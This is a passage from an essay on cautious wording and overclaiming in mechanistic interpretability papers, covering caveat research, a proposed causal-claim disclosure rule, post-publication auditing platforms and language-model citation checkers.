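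The evidence doesn't rule out a penalty for caution, but it gives authors little reason to expect a large one. None of these studies measured citation by other researchers, which is different from coverage by health journalists. Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads became one of the best known in interpretability despite hedging with "might", but one paper can't show how caution affects the average paper.

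Publicity about overstatement may also help, and it takes little effort. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from before and after the 2014 study attracted attention. The share with causal overstatements fell from 28% to 13%. However, the rate had been 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been a bad year, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

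### General caution and specific limits

The opposite objection is that hedges are so routine that they tell readers nothing. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* similarly argues that stock phrases in journalism, such as "a single study showed", can leave a result sounding too certain because they don't explain what scientists are unsure about.

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) found that even a general caveat like "Further research is needed" made researchers seem more cautious. But a general caveat doesn't tell readers which part of the claim to doubt. A reported effect might disappear in another model, or it might be real but not causal, and these possibilities matter to different people.

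One way to judge a caveat is to ask whether an author could paste it unchanged into any other paper. The invented sentences on the left of this table would fit almost any paper, while those on the right are specific to a particular study.

| General caution | Specific limit |
|---|---|
| "These results are preliminary." | "We trained the probe once, on 200 template sentences." |
| "The circuit may be incomplete." | "Without these heads, accuracy fell only from 90% to 70%, so other parts of the model can do much of the task." |
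| "Our findings may not generalise." | "The effect disappeared when we reworded the prompts as questions." |

Authors should also drop hedges that their evidence makes unnecessary. Adams and colleagues recommend direct causal wording for most experiments, so that "may" keeps its meaning when it appears.

Readers outside the field probably miss fine distinctions between hedges. A 2020 study by Bratton and colleagues cites research in which readers consistently ranked "causes" and "can cause" as stronger than other phrases, but did not consistently rank "may cause" and "is associated with" against each other. An author who wants a policymaker to know that a result came from a probe should say plainly that nobody changed anything inside the model.

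### The disclosure rule

In their own *Position* paper, Lin and Liu propose that conferences add a rule about causal claims to their submission checklists. It has five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to single out that cause.
3. The main text has a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
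4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what happens to their conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu use the GPT-2 Small circuit for identifying indirect objects as an example. They suggest that, under the rule, the abstract would present a causal claim based on activation patching, on the assumption that the circuit is complete and has no parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues had already tested the circuit for completeness, and it failed the hardest tests, so they would have had to write that it leaves out part of the mechanism. The rule would still have been useful, because it would have put that result in the abstract, where citing authors are more likely to see it.

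The most serious objection is that the sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu anticipate this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. But they also provide templates for authors to copy, which makes boilerplate easier to produce. Authors can also satisfy the fourth part with a single sentence about what would count against their claims, without running any tests. Lin and Liu's short statement of the rule is stricter and would be harder to fake, because it requires authors to "test or stress at least one core assumption".

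Authors can make such a test more demanding by fixing the pass mark in advance, but the pass mark is informative only if they also report any change in what they measured. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer, to avoid quietly weakening a claim that failed. One threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. The planned prediction method gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measurements, so the model passed automatically. McCann discloses this and gives more weight to a comparison between separately trained models, which failed with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

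Other critics might say that interpretability is engineering, or that the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu reply that papers that avoid causal language are exempt, and that all others already rely on assumptions and only have to state them. They cite econometrics as a precedent. Stating assumptions did not end the arguments there, as they admit, but it let critics dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole paper.

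### Citing without strengthening

An author can cite a finding accurately by checking the original paper, stating the same scope, naming the kind of evidence and citing the most important later test. For example, "Meng and colleagues showed that language models store facts in their middle layers" would be better written as "Using activation patching, Meng and colleagues found that middle-layer MLPs help GPT-2 XL recall simple facts, but Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J such results barely predict which layer is best to edit."

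From the sound version, readers learn which model each team studied and that they shouldn't use the first result to choose where to edit. Citing later work can also justify firmer wording, as it would have for Leask and colleagues' sentence about the Othello model.

The main drawback is time. If each check takes ten minutes, a survey writer with 150 references needs 25 hours. Researchers writing ordinary papers could check only the claims that their own argument depends on. The average benefit may be modest, since Chen and colleagues found only slightly lower fidelity in papers that also cited an intermediary. But every claim in a survey is worth checking, because so many later authors copy from surveys. A survey could also list the model, the kind of evidence and any later tests beside each claim, so that other authors could copy the limits along with the finding.

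### Shared records of what a claim depends on

One author's careful citation cannot fix every problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper showed that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare. Someone who cited only one of the first two papers could have quoted it exactly and still misled readers.

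Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers keep reviewing work after publication. People could post replications, negative results and small corrections that would never make a paper of their own. Much of this material already exists but is scattered. For example, a comment on LessWrong reports that a retest of the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method recovered only a fraction of the original effect. An author who found the original paper through a database would probably never see that comment.

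The platform would also have pages for individual claims, linked to the experiments, plots and assumptions behind them. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. The links would also help readers avoid double counting, because they could see when five apparently separate statements come from one experiment.

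Claims could also receive grades. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, software scores how close a circuit is to minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. The score, from 0 to 1, is based on how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, and thresholds such as 0.95 and 0.60 turn it into a letter grade. But grades will change citations only if citing authors look at them. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence in a table, and several later authors still dropped the "might". A score of 0.82 could also look more precise than the judgements behind it, and Lan and colleagues stress that scores would be suggestions for people to check.

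Audits can catch errors that better wording wouldn't. Lan and colleagues imagine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The researchers patch a component, see the probability of "urgent" rise and conclude that the component matters. The auditors instead compare the model's raw scores (*z*) for the two answers:

Δ = *z*(urgent) − *z*(not urgent)

Suppose the patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 30% to 40%, but also raises "not urgent" from 40% to 55%, with the added probability coming from other words. Δ then falls from −0.29 to −0.32, so the model's output shifts slightly further towards the wrong answer even though the study's own measure improved.

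The proposal's main weakness is that the platform has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, but they hope that public records of reviews and replications will count towards careers, as contributions to open-source software can. Smaller efforts can start without a platform. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

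Researchers could also map the citations to a single claim, as Greenberg did. Greenberg's map had 675 citations, so a similar one would take about 56 hours at five minutes per citation. Spending that long is practical for a claim as influential as the one about induction heads, but not for every finding.

### What an automated checker can compare

Language models could do some of this work cheaply. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study, eight models made 1,468 judgements about claims for about $139, or roughly nine cents each. A language model can compare a citing sentence with the passage it cites and check whether the sentence omits the name of the model studied, the task or a hedge such as "may". It can also compare a paper's abstract with its limitations section.

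Lan and colleagues built a simple tool of this kind for circuit claims. A language model reads an explanation and checks whether it gives evidence for each of ten points, such as tests on new data and comparisons with a random baseline. Missing or unclear evidence counts as a failure. A toy description of the indirect-object circuit passed eight points and failed two, because it gave no evidence that the circuit stayed the same across repeated runs or when the search had to break ties. The tool is a useful reminder for authors, but Lan and colleagues report no error rate. It also checks only the written explanation, so it can't detect experiments that researchers ran but left out, like the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test.

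Checkers are least reliable at judging how strong a claim a sentence makes, which is the question that matters most here. The models in the pilot study agreed only moderately on this, and the strictest found gaps in almost twice as many claims as the most lenient. A conference's choice of model would therefore affect how many authors it accused of overclaiming. The models' confidence ratings don't show which judgements to trust, because different models' ratings barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11). Agreement between models doesn't prove a judgement right either, since they were trained on much of the same literature and could all misread a verb in the same way.

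In 48% of cases, all seven of the main models agreed on whether a claim had a gap. A journal could use several models from different companies, show authors the claims that every model flags, and leave the disputed ones to human reviewers. Showing authors the claim and the evidence side by side would help more than giving them a score. An author can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, and may only need to change a verb to fix a real gap.
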